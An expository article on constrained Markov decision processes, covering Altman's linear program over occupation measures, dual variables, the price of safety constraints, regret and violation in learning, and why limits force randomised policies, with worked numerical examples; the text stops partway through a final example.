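# Constrained Markov decision processes and the price of mandatory safety constraints

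## Markov decision processes, constraints and three kinds of loss

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models step-by-step decisions in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some other expected total, such as the number of accidents, under a fixed limit. Engineers have long used CMDPs for systems such as communication networks, where they want high throughput but can tolerate only so much delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the CMDP as the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error and must limit the damage they do in the process. Respecting a limit usually reduces the reward an agent can collect. An agent that has to learn how to respect the limit typically suffers a further loss while it learns, and the two losses are easy to confuse.

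### States, actions, policies and value

The constrained model builds on the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from the 1950s. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a warehouse robot's position and battery level. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving to the next aisle or recharging. For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the reward is the number the agent collects for that step. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, explain the model's appeal by noting that decisions usually bring in or use up money, time or other resources now and also influence what happens later, so the most profitable action today may be a poor one overall.

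The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The modeller can make this assumption less restrictive by including relevant history in the state. For example, if a robot's motor fails more often after a week of heavy loads, adding the recent loads to the state makes the assumption hold again, but it also makes the model larger.

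A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1, so that the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and randomised otherwise. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that there is no standard terminology for policies, and some authors reserve "deterministic" for rules that also stay the same over time.

An episode is one run of H steps from a fixed starting state. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, since a robot with one step left has little reason to recharge. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, therefore let the policy change from step to step. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, get the same effect by making a separate copy of every state for every step, so that the state includes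 the time.

The value of a policy π is the total reward it collects in an episode, on average:

V(π) = E[ r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

Here s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h, r is the reward, and E is the average over all the ways the episode could go, given the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. We get the same value by multiplying the reward of each state-action pair by the expected number of visits to that pair and adding up the products. These expected visit counts are the policy's occupation measure, and they are the variables in the linear program that solves constrained problems.

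### Adding a limit

A CMDP has everything an MDP has, plus at least one further number for each state and action, the cost c. The cost might count incidents, litres of fuel or minutes of delay. Its expected total over an episode has the same form as the value:

C(π) = E[ c(s_1, a_1) + c(s_2, a_2) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ]

With τ for the limit, the constrained problem is:

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ τ

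If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and a policy is feasible when it satisfies all of them. Efroni and colleagues assume that at least one feasible policy exists, since otherwise the problem has no solution. Papers state the same problem using different conventions. Efroni and colleagues minimise a main cost where others maximise a reward, and they write the limit as α. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) shifts the costs so that the limit is always zero.

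Why keep the cost apart from the reward at all? One could simply subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. The objection in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is that penalties can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantee it. A penalised total of 8 might come from a careful agent that does moderately well, or from a careless one that does so well that it can absorb the penalties. In a CMDP the careless agent's policy is infeasible, and no amount of reward makes up for that. (Penalties do come back later as a way of solving the constrained problem, with the size of the penalty chosen to suit the limit.)

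A limit on an expected total is a fairly weak guarantee, because it restricts the average number of accidents without forbidding them. In the textbook's drone example, avoiding collisions is a requirement on each state the drone passes through, while a battery reserve may be a requirement on the mission as a whole. The formula above fits the battery requirement much better than the collision requirement. Even a "hard constraint", as Zuo and Stradi use the term, only requires that, with high probability over the whole of learning, the policy's expected costs stay within the limits in every episode, including during exploration. An episode in which the policy meets this requirement can still end in an accident.

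### A literature older than its standard textbook

The study of CMDPs is much older than Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which most papers on the subject cite as their starting point. Cyrus Derman's *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) showed that linear programming could find the best rules for several problems of controlling a system with finitely many states. His 1970 book has a chapter on problems with constraints.

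Two years after the book, Derman and Arthur Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* gave an algorithm for minimising the long-run average cost under constraints on how often the process visits each state-action pair. Earlier work had solved this problem only where no deterministic policy could split the states into two or more groups that the process never leaves once inside. Derman and Veinott removed that restriction. Lodewijk Kallenberg, who was inspired by Derman's book and began a doctorate in Leiden in 1976, extended the linear programming approach and published a monograph on it in 1983.

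This build-up was slow partly for technical reasons. Feinberg and Shwartz recount that until the early 1980s most research on MDPs focused on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a problem and picks the best action at each state. The method needs a single objective. When a policy must also keep a second total under a limit, whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on how much the policy adds to that total elsewhere, and dynamic programming usually cannot solve the problem directly.

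Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, found a way to keep using dynamic programming under a constraint. They maximized long-run average reward subject to a limit on long-run average cost, such as a limit on how often a computer system crashes. They attached a Lagrange multiplier (an exchange rate between cost and reward) to the cost, which turned the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones that dynamic programming could solve. They noted that little had been written on long-run averages under constraints and pointed to only four earlier works, including books by Derman and Kallenberg. Ross treated problems with any number of constraints in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989).

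Altman unified all this. His book treats discounted totals and long-run averages in one framework, develops linear programming and Lagrange multipliers side by side, and extends the theory to infinitely many states. Later authors sometimes also credit him with results that others proved first. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits Altman with showing that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that does not change over time and may have to randomise. Beutler and Ross had proved a result of this kind fourteen years before Altman's book, for one constraint on a long-run average and under an assumption about which states the process can reach.

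### An agent that can ask for review

A small example shows most of what a constraint does. In each episode, an agent completes one piece of work and then either acts on it directly or submits it to a person for review first. Acting directly earns more but causes an incident more often.

| Action | Reward | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 10 | 0.10 |
| Submit for review | 7 | 0.02 |

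The limit τ is 0.05 expected incidents per episode. The CMDP has one decision state and one step, so H = 1, and the cost of an action is its incident probability. The lower reward for review reflects delay and the reviewer's time. The agent may use review in some episodes and skip it in others, so review here is not a checkpoint that every piece of work has to pass.

Always acting directly breaks the limit, since its incident probability of 0.10 is more than 0.05. Always submitting for review has an incident probability of 0.02, which satisfies the limit with a slack of 0.03. No policy can leave more slack, because every mixture of the two actions has an incident probability of at least 0.02. The largest slack that any policy can leave is called the Slater margin, ρ, so here ρ = 0.03. With several constraints, each policy is measured by its smallest slack, and ρ is the largest such value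 over all policies.

An agent rarely knows ρ at the start. Zuo and Stradi assume instead that it knows one safe policy, the baseline policy, and an upper bound on that policy's expected cost. The initial margin, d, is the limit minus this bound. If the agent knows only that review keeps the incident probability below 0.04, then d is 0.01, although the true slack is 0.03. The initial margin can never exceed the Slater margin. It can be far smaller, either because the baseline policy has much less slack than the safest policy or because, as here, the bound on its cost is loose.

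### Price, violation and regret

Write V_max for the best value that any policy can reach when there is no constraint, and V_τ for the best value among policies that satisfy the limit τ. The price of the constraint is the difference:

price = V_max − V_τ

The price is never negative, because a constraint can only remove policies, and it is zero when the best unconstrained policy already keeps within the limit. In the example, always acting directly achieves V_max, which is 10. That policy is infeasible and no other reaches 10, while always submitting for review is feasible and earns 7, so the price is more than 0 and at most 3 per episode. Finding the exact price requires solving the constrained problem. The definition doesn't involve learning, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of the model loses this much return per episode for as long as the rule stands. The price therefore measures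 the loss from a permanent safety rule.

"Price" also has another meaning in this literature. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes the Lagrange multiplier as the price of violating a constraint. The multiplier is a rate, the reward gained per unit by which the limit loosens, whereas the price defined above is a total.

Violation and regret come in when the agent has to learn. Efroni and colleagues describe the usual setting: the agent does not know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs, and it plays K episodes, choosing a policy π_k for episode k on the basis of what it has seen so far. Some of those policies may break the limit. Violation measures by how much:

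violation = Σ max(0, C(π_k) − τ), added up over the K episodes

This is positive violation, which counts only the excesses. Many results concern signed violation, which sums C(π_k) − τ without the "max", so that a cautious episode cancels part of an unsafe one. For example, an agent that acts directly in 30 episodes and submits for review in 70 has a signed violation of 30 × 0.05 − 70 × 0.03 = −0.6, which is within its allowance, but a positive violation of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. Stradi and colleagues prefer the positive measure because it stops a learner from making up for large early violations by playing very safe policies afterwards. The right measure depends on the harm. Signed violation seems sensible if the cost is fuel, since fuel saved later makes up for fuel burned earlier, but it is hard to see how a run of quiet episodes could undo injuries. Either way, violation is the figure that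 bears on how much unsafe behaviour to expect during training.

Regret is the reward that the agent loses because it has to learn:

regret = K × V_τ − Σ V(π_k), with the sum over the K episodes

The benchmark is V_τ, the value of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than K, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But a bound on regret is of little use without a bound on violation. Efroni and colleagues note that regret can be negative in a single episode, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than any feasible one. In the review example, an agent that always acts directly earns 10 and has negative regret in every episode, but it also breaks the limit each time.

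The choice of benchmark matters just as much. In an MDP without constraints the natural comparison is with the best policy of all, and *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines regret in that way. Suppose one measured a constrained learner against the same standard. Its total shortfall would split into two parts:

K × V_max − Σ V(π_k) = K × price + regret

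The identity needs no assumptions because it only adds and subtracts K × V_τ. But its two parts behave very differently as K grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 1 per episode and that regret after K episodes is 50 × √K. After 100 episodes, the agent has lost 100 to the price and 500 to learning. After 2,500 episodes, it has lost 2,500 to each. After a million, it has lost 1,000,000 to the price and only 50,000 to learning. A theorem showing that regret per episode goes to zero therefore does not limit the loss from the price.

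Some theorems do compare the learner with a fraction of the unconstrained optimum, V_max. When the costs can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, no algorithm can guarantee that constraint violation and regret against the best feasible policy both grow more slowly than K. Stradi and colleagues therefore use ρ/(1 + ρ) times V_max as the benchmark. They compute ρ more strictly than above, from the worst state-action pair that a policy visits and the worst episode. If ρ is 0.5, the benchmark is one third of V_max, so a learner can lose two thirds of V_max in every episode while its average regret per episode still goes to zero.

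## Altman's linear program over occupation measures

Altman turns a constrained problem into a linear program, in which the modeller maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The modeller chooses how often the process should visit each state-action pair, rather than choosing an action for each state. Standard solvers handle linear programs with many thousands of variables.

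### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction, which is dynamic programming for a fixed number of steps, picks in each state the action with the highest sum of reward now and expected value later:

V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s' | s, a) × V_{h+1}(s') ]

Here p(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving to s', the sum runs over all next states, and the value after step H is zero. The recursion relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal from the state the agent has reached, whatever it did earlier. Other branches the episode might have taken don't matter.

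A limit on a whole-episode total makes those other branches matter. Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to aisle A or aisle B with equal probability, and the robot makes one delivery there, fast or slowly. A fast delivery causes an incident with probability 0.1 and a slow one never does. Speed is worth 4 extra units of reward in aisle A but only 1 in aisle B, and the limit is 0.05 expected incidents per episode. Going fast in both aisles gives 0.1 expected incidents, which exceeds the limit. Going fast only in A gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which meets the limit exactly, and gains 2 units on average. The best policy goes slowly in B because using the allowance in A gains more reward, even though an episode that reaches B never visits A.

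Backward induction cannot take this into account. If it ignores the limit, the robot goes fast in both aisles. If it applies the limit separately in each aisle, the robot can go fast only half the time in either, and the average gain falls from 2 to 1.25. Efroni and colleagues conclude more generally that Bellman's principle may fail under constraints. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy for a constrained long-run problem can violate the principle.

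The trouble comes from averaging over runs. When the limit must hold on every run, the agent can treat its remaining allowance as part of the state. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* shows that a problem with such a limit on a discounted loss becomes a standard MDP. Even for expected totals, *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (2000) constructs an optimal policy using dynamic programming, though the construction needs more than the recursion above.

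### Visits as variables

For an episode of H steps, let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. Added up over the steps, these probabilities give the expected visit counts that make up the policy's occupation measure, so

V(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) × r(s, a)  and  C(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) × c(s, a)

with both sums over all steps, states and actions. The rewards and costs are fixed numbers, so both totals are linear in q. They are generally not linear in the policy's own probabilities, because the chance of reaching a state at step 3 depends on a product of choices made at steps 1 and 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the gain in these terms: a problem that is nonconvex in the policy's parameters becomes a linear program in the visit frequencies.

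Many papers use a run without a fixed end and multiply the reward at time t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and t starts at 0. The occupation measure is then

x(s, a) = Σ γ^t × Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over all t

One can also read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. Then x(s, a) is the expected number of visits to (s, a) before the run ends, and the entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), the expected length of the run. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) recall this interpretation from earlier work in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*.

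### The flow equations

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupation measure of some policy. For example, a robot cannot leave the loading bay five times if it has entered only twice. The flow equations express this constraint between entries and exits.

To derive them for the discounted case, take all the visits to a state s and separate time 0 from the rest. At time 0 the process is in s with some starting probability, β(s). To be in s at a later time t, it must have been in some state s' at time t − 1, taken some action a' there and then moved to s. The probability of this is the sum of p(s | s', a') × Pr(s_{t−1} = s', a_{t−1} = a') over all pairs. Multiplying by γ^t, adding up over t and taking one factor of γ outside the sum gives

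Σ_a x(s, a) = β(s) + γ Σ_{s', a'} p(s | s', a') × x(s', a')

The left side counts departures from s, since every visit ends with an action. The right side counts arrivals, either at the start or from a previous step. The full program is:

maximise Σ r(s, a) × x(s, a)

subject to

- Σ c(s, a) × x(s, a) ≤ τ
- the flow equation for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair

Each further limit adds one inequality. The finite-horizon version, which Efroni and colleagues write out, has a separate variable q_h(s, a) for each step h. Its flow equations link each step to the one before and contain no γ. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the program has 50,000 variables and 5,000 flow equations, plus one inequality for each limit.

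Every policy satisfies the flow equations. The program would still be of little use if it also had solutions that no policy could produce, but in the discounted case it has none. Given any solution x, define a policy by dividing each pair's frequency by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

In states with a total of zero, the policy can do anything, since the process never gets there. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the argument that the visit totals of π match those in x. Once the policy is fixed, the flow equations have one unknown per state, the total number of visits to it, and they have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The true visit totals of π and the totals in x both solve these equations, so they must be equal.

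The same argument shows that memory doesn't help. A policy that depends on the whole history also has an occupation measure, and the division rule turns that measure into a memoryless policy with the same reward and cost. For the finite-horizon case without constraints, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that a solution of the program within ε of the optimum yields a policy within ε of optimal.

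### A robot whose motor overheats

Consider a delivery robot with two states, a cool motor and a hot one, and two actions, fast and slow.

| Motor | Speed | Reward | Expected damaged loads | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Fast | 10 | 0 | Hot with probability 1/3, otherwise cool |
| Cool | Slow | 5 | 0 | Cool |
| Hot | Fast | 10 | 0.1 | Hot |
| Hot | Slow | 5 | 0 | Cool |

The robot starts cool, and γ is 0.75, so a run lasts four steps on average. The limit τ is 0.08 damaged loads per run. Write x_CF for the visits to "cool, fast", x_CS for "cool, slow", and x_HF and x_HS likewise for the hot motor. The program is:

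maximise 10 x_CF + 5 x_CS + 10 x_HF + 5 x_HS

subject to

- 0.1 x_HF ≤ 0.08
- x_CF + x_CS = 1 + 0.5 x_CF + 0.75 x_CS + 0.75 x_HS
- x_HF + x_HS = 0.25 x_CF + 0.75 x_HF
- all four variables ≥ 0

The 0.5 in the flow equation for the cool state is γ times the two-thirds chance of staying cool, and the 0.25 in the equation for the hot state is γ times the one-third chance of heating up.

The limit caps x_HF at 0.8, and the best solution reaches that cap. Driving slowly with a cool motor is never optimal here, so x_CS = 0. The two flow equations then give x_CF = 2.72 and x_HS = 0.48. The visits add up to 4, as required. The reward is 27.2 + 8 + 2.4 = 37.6, and the expected damage is exactly 0.08.

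The policy's probability of choosing an action in a given state is the occupation measure of that state-action pair divided by the total for the state. With a cool motor the robot always drives fast. With a hot motor it drives fast with probability 0.8/1.28 = 0.625 and slowly with probability 0.375, so the single limit produces one randomised choice. Without the limit the robot would always drive fast, earn 40 and damage 0.2 loads per run, so the price of the constraint is 2.4 per run. The best deterministic policy within the limit slows down whenever the motor is hot and earns only 36.

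This policy is tailored to a cool start. If the robot starts hot under the same policy, it damages 0.16 loads per run on average, twice the limit. The best policy for a hot start drives fast with a hot motor only 38% of the time. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, stress this difference from ordinary MDPs, where one policy can be optimal from every starting state. An operator who solves a CMDP for one mix of starting conditions and then meets another may both get a lower return and exceed the limit.

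### The dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has a variable W(s) for each flow equation and a variable λ for the limit:

minimise Σ β(s) × W(s) + λτ

subject to

- W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s' | s, a) × W(s') for every pair (s, a)
- λ ≥ 0

(Tercan and Ozay require totals to be at least τ instead of at most τ, so some of their signs are reversed.) For a fixed value of the Lagrange multiplier λ, the inequalities are the discounted form of the Bellman recursion, with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. At the optimum, W(s) is the most of this reduced reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, at least for states that the process can reach.

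For the robot, the dual solution is W(cool) = 36, W(hot) = 32 and λ = 20. With a hot motor, driving fast is worth 10 − 2 + 0.75 × 32 = 32, and driving slowly is worth 5 + 0.75 × 36 = 32. Because the two actions tie, the dual values alone do not determine the probability of 0.625. The dual objective is 36 + 20 × 0.08 = 37.6, which equals the reward from the original program. Any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on what policies within the limit can earn, so no such policy can earn more than 37.6.

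The starting distribution β appears only in the dual's objective, so the same W and λ remain feasible for any other starting distribution. Tercan and Ozay use this to bound the best value from a new start without solving the problem again. For a robot that starts hot, the bound is 32 + 1.6 = 33.6, which happens to be the exact optimum. They compared three such bounds numerically, and the one from this method was the tightest.

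The dual form came first. In *The Linear Programming Approach*, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre trace the method to work by De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s, and note that the earliest papers rewrote the optimality equations as a linear program, which leads to the dual. Constraints are easier to add to the program over occupation measures, where each takes one line.

### Discounted, average and total costs

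The first part of Altman's book covers only finite models. The second part extends to infinite state spaces and adds undiscounted total cost. The linear program has much the same form throughout, but the assumptions behind it differ a good deal.

With finitely many states and actions, the discounted case needs very few further assumptions, because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, however the states connect. The reward and all the costs must have the same discount factor, because they are all computed from a single occupation measure. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem of Feinberg's that, with many different discount factors, even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

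For a long-run average, x(s, a) is the fraction of time that the process spends on each pair. The fractions add up to 1, and the flow equations become

Σ_a x(s, a) = Σ_{s', a'} p(s | s', a') × x(s', a')

The starting distribution no longer appears in the linear program. This is harmless if every policy leads to a single recurrent class (a group of states to which the process keeps returning forever), because the long-run fractions are then the same from every start. In *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, Altman and Gaitsgory (1993) make this kind of assumption for average costs but allow any structure for discounted ones.

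Without the assumption, the simple program can give a wrong answer. For example, a robot might earn 1 per step in its own warehouse, while it would earn 10 per step in a second warehouse that it cannot reach. The program puts all the weight on the second warehouse and returns an average of 10. A limit on incidents could also appear to be met when it isn't, because the program could offset incidents in the first warehouse with quiet time that the robot never spends in the second. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre explain that a linear program with extra variables can handle such models, but that a policy optimal from every starting state requires much stronger assumptions.

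Undiscounted total costs need the most care. Suppose the robot works until it finishes a job, and the cost counts everything up to that point. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints*, describe two difficulties. Some policies may never finish, which makes their visit counts infinite, and the program may have solutions that match no policy. For example, suppose there is a loop of states that the robot never enters. If each state in the loop receives 7 visits from the previous state and passes 7 to the next, the program's balance equations hold even though the robot never makes those visits. Discounting rules this out, because each state's count x would have to satisfy x = γx, which is true only when x is zero.

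Dufour and Piunovskiy give an example with infinitely many states in which the phantom visits change the answer. The states are the integers, and the process starts at 0 and stays there, so the total reward can only be 0. From any other state it would move up one number at a time, skipping 0, and collect a reward of (1/2)^i at each positive number i. The flow equations also allow a stream of visits that rises from minus infinity through every non-zero state, and with the limit in the example, the program gives a reward of 1.

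Altman deals with the first difficulty, infinite visit counts, by assuming that the model is transient or absorbing. Roughly, this means that under every stationary policy the process must end up in a final state after a finite expected number of visits to each other state. In a model with infinitely many states, this assumption alone does not exclude phantom visits. Suppose the process moves up the integers one at a time and stops at 0. It visits each negative integer at most once, but the flow equations still allow a stream of visits from minus infinity.

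### Infinitely many states

A queue with no maximum length has infinitely many states, so its linear program has infinitely many variables. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* proves that, for discounted costs, stationary policies remain optimal and the program still finds them. Because a solver can't be expected to finish such a program in a finite number of operations, the paper also gives two finite approximation schemes and proves that their values and policies converge to the optimal ones. The infinite problem is sometimes easier to solve than the finite one, and for several finite queues that share a server, the paper uses the solution for unlimited queues to build a nearly optimal policy.

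Infinite models also need a limit on how fast costs grow. If a queue doubles in length at every step and the cost is proportional to its length, then with γ = 0.75 the discounted cost of step t grows like 1.5^t and the total is infinite. Bounded costs rule this out, and so do weaker conditions such as the existence of a Lyapunov function. This is a non-negative function of the state that falls, on average, by at least one plus the size of the current cost at every step until the process ends, so its starting value is an upper limit on the total cost. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) uses transience or Lyapunov conditions to show that the original program and its dual have the same optimal value for countably many states.

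With long-run average costs, the linear program can leave out some policies even when costs are bounded. If a policy lets jobs arrive faster than the server completes them, the queue grows without bound, and the fraction of time spent at any particular length tends to zero. The limiting fractions then don't add up to 1, so the program excludes the policy, even if it has the lowest average cost.

Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, treated the infinite case geometrically and showed that the discounted occupation measures of all policies form a compact convex set. Convexity means that a weighted average of two policies' measures is also the measure of some policy, and compactness ensures that some policy attains the best value rather than only approaching it. Borkar also showed that the set's extreme points, or corners, come from deterministic policies.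 A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, so an unconstrained MDP never needs randomisation. A limit cuts through the set and can create new corners, and the robot's best policy corresponds to one of these. Borkar assumed for convenience that every state can reach every other under all stationary policies, but remarked that much of the theory holds under weaker assumptions.

Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* lists seven kinds of cost and finds that the approach fits all but the risk-sensitive cost, where the costs of successive steps multiply instead of adding up. *Occupation measures for controlled Markov processes* (Bhatt and Borkar, 1996) extends the approach to much more general state spaces, including continuous ones.

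### Total costs after Altman

Dufour and Piunovskiy replaced Altman's assumption on total costs with weaker ones. When there are finitely many actions, they mainly require that the linear program for each cost alone, without the constraints, has a finite optimum. An optimal solution of the constrained program then yields an optimal stationary policy, even if the process never ends under other policies.

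In one example, a landlord wants to sell a house. Each month brings one of six offers, from £100,000 to £200,000 in steps of £20,000. An empty house costs £500 a month, and a tenant brings in a net £500 but prevents a sale. The landlord wants the highest expected price, subject to an expected selling time of at most 24 months and expected net costs of at most £10,000. Altman's theory does not apply, because the landlord could refuse every offer and never sell.

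The optimal expected price is £167,100, and both limits bind. The solution includes 0.643 visits to "accept £160,000" and 1.420 visits to "wait" at the same offer with no tenant, so the landlord should accept that offer with probability 0.643/2.063, or about 0.31. At £100,000 the landlord should invite a tenant with probability 0.82 and otherwise wait. If tenants arrived more readily than they left, the landlord could make money indefinitely by not selling. The program for net costs would then have no finite optimum, and the theorem would not apply even with its weaker assumptions.

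Piunovskiy and Zhang showed that, with J constraints, some mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal. They assume non-negative costs, some continuity conditions, and that any policy with an infinite expected number of visits also has an infinite total for the objective or for one of the constraints. In a mixture, the agent picks one of the policies at random before the first step and follows it to the end.

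The robot's solution also has this form, because its discounted run ends at a random time. With probability 0.4 the robot drives fast throughout the run, and with probability 0.6 it slows down whenever the motor is hot. This gives the same visit frequencies, expected reward and expected damage as driving fast with probability 0.625 each time the motor is hot. But the risk is distributed differently across runs, because under the lottery all the damage comes from the 40% of runs in which the robot never slows down.

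Some optimal policies are not mixtures of deterministic stationary policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang adapt an example in which an agent can stay in a waiting state or leave it. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step to decide whether to leave waits two steps on average. A deterministic stationary policy either leaves after one step or stays forever, so the average wait under any mixture of such policies is either one step or infinite.

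## How a constraint changes the optimal policy

Without constraints, an agent with finitely many states and actions never needs to randomise, and a single policy can be optimal from every starting state. A limit on expected cost can make randomising necessary and make the optimal policy depend on the starting state. Even under an optimal policy, some individual runs can go far over the limit.

### How much randomising a limit requires

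In the review example, suppose the agent acts directly with probability p and otherwise submits its work. Its expected incidents are 0.10p + 0.02(1 − p), which reaches the limit of 0.05 at p = 0.375. The agent then earns 8.125 per episode. The only deterministic policy within the limit, always submitting, earns 7.

A larger problem might seem to need a coin in every state, but a count of variables in the linear program over occupation measures shows that it doesn't. First turn each limit into an equation by adding a slack variable z ≥ 0 for the unused allowance:

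Σ c(s, a) × x(s, a) + z = τ

With S states and m limits, the program now has S + m equations. If it has an optimal solution, it has one at a vertex, where at most S + m variables are positive. If more were positive, one could raise some slightly and lower others while keeping every equation true, and could also make the opposite change. The point would then lie in the middle of a line segment of feasible solutions, so it could not be a vertex.

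Every state that the process visits needs at least one positive variable, because the agent must do something there. If the process visits all S states, this uses S of the S + m places and leaves m for additional actions. If it never reaches some states, removing them and their flow equations still leaves m. So m limits require at most m more actions than a deterministic policy uses. These could be one extra action in each of m states or several in one state. If a limit has allowance to spare, its z is positive and takes up a place, so only limits that bind can add an action.

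Ross proved this bound for long-run averages in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, assuming that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent class. One flow equation is then redundant, but the visit fractions must add up to 1, so the number of equations is again S + m. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved the same bound for discounted totals with countably many states in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. A robot with 10,000 states and one limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. It may not need to randomise at all. For example, the dispatcher who sends robots fast in aisle A and slowly in aisle B uses the allowance exactly without randomising.

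### A coin between two policies

Beutler and Ross had found the form of the optimal policy for one limit a few years earlier, using their Lagrange multiplier λ. As λ rises from zero, the average cost of the policy with the highest penalised reward (reward minus λ times cost) never increases. At some critical λ, this average cost either equals the limit or jumps from above it to below it. If it jumps, two deterministic policies tie for the highest penalised reward at that λ, one with an average cost above the limit and the other below it.

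The agent then tosses a biased coin at every step to decide which of the two policies to follow for that step. Any such mixture of the tied policies still earns the maximum penalised reward. As the bias of the coin changes, the average cost moves continuously from one policy's cost to the other's, so some bias meets the limit exactly. Call the resulting policy f, and write V and C for long-run average reward and cost. For any other policy u within the limit,

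V(u) ≤ V(f) − λ × (τ − C(u)) ≤ V(f)

The first inequality holds because f has the highest penalised reward and its cost is exactly τ, and the second holds because u's cost does not exceed the limit. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross report that the two policies need to differ in only one state.

The right bias for the coin depends on how the policy changes the time spent in each state. Suppose the robot with the overheating motor runs forever and can slow down only when the motor is hot. If it always drives fast, the motor ends up permanently hot and the robot damages 0.1 loads per step. If it always slows down when the motor is hot, it damages none. If it flips a fair coin at each hot step, it damages 0.02 loads per step, because each slow step cools the motor, which then takes three steps on average to heat up again, so the motor is hot only 40% of the time. To reach 0.05, the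 robot must drive fast on 80% of the steps when the motor is hot.

For the same reason, the odds in a lottery between whole-run policies differ from those of the coin at each step. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum give a formula for them in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. When a lottery replaces the coin in one state, each action's weight is the number of visits the randomised policy makes to that state-action pair, divided by the number of visits the state would receive if the agent always took that action there. In the original discounted problem, the randomised policy makes 0.8 visits to "hot, fast" and a robot that always drives fast makes 2, so the lottery's weight is 0.4. With several limits, Denardo and colleagues show that the policies in the lottery can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

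A schedule can also replace randomization if only the long-run average matters. Ross showed that a round-robin policy is optimal when there is a single constraint. Ma and Makowski alternate between two stationary policies to steer the running average cost to a target, and *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* presents a method that switches policies whenever the process reaches a predetermined state. In some models with infinitely many states, these time-sharing policies are easy to compute although no optimal stationary policy is available.

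### Why re-solving halfway changes the plan

Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to branch A or branch B. In A, the reward and cost are always zero. In B, the agent can take a risk that gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or do nothing. The expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

The best plan from the start is to take the risk whenever the agent reaches B. This plan has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and an expected reward of 5. Suppose instead that the agent solves the problem again when it reaches B, with the same limit of 0.5. Always taking the risk would now have an expected cost of 1, so under the new solution the agent takes it only half the time. Measured from the start, an agent that re-solves in this way has an expected reward of 2.5 and an expected cost of 0.25, which is half the limit.

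Haviv's example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* goes in the other direction. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the numbers. On average, the process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. A fair coin flip sends it to one of two places. The first is a region with no reward, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. The second is a state y, where the agent has two options. Option a earns $10 per step. Option b earns $20 per step, but the process then spends 10% of its time in bad states.

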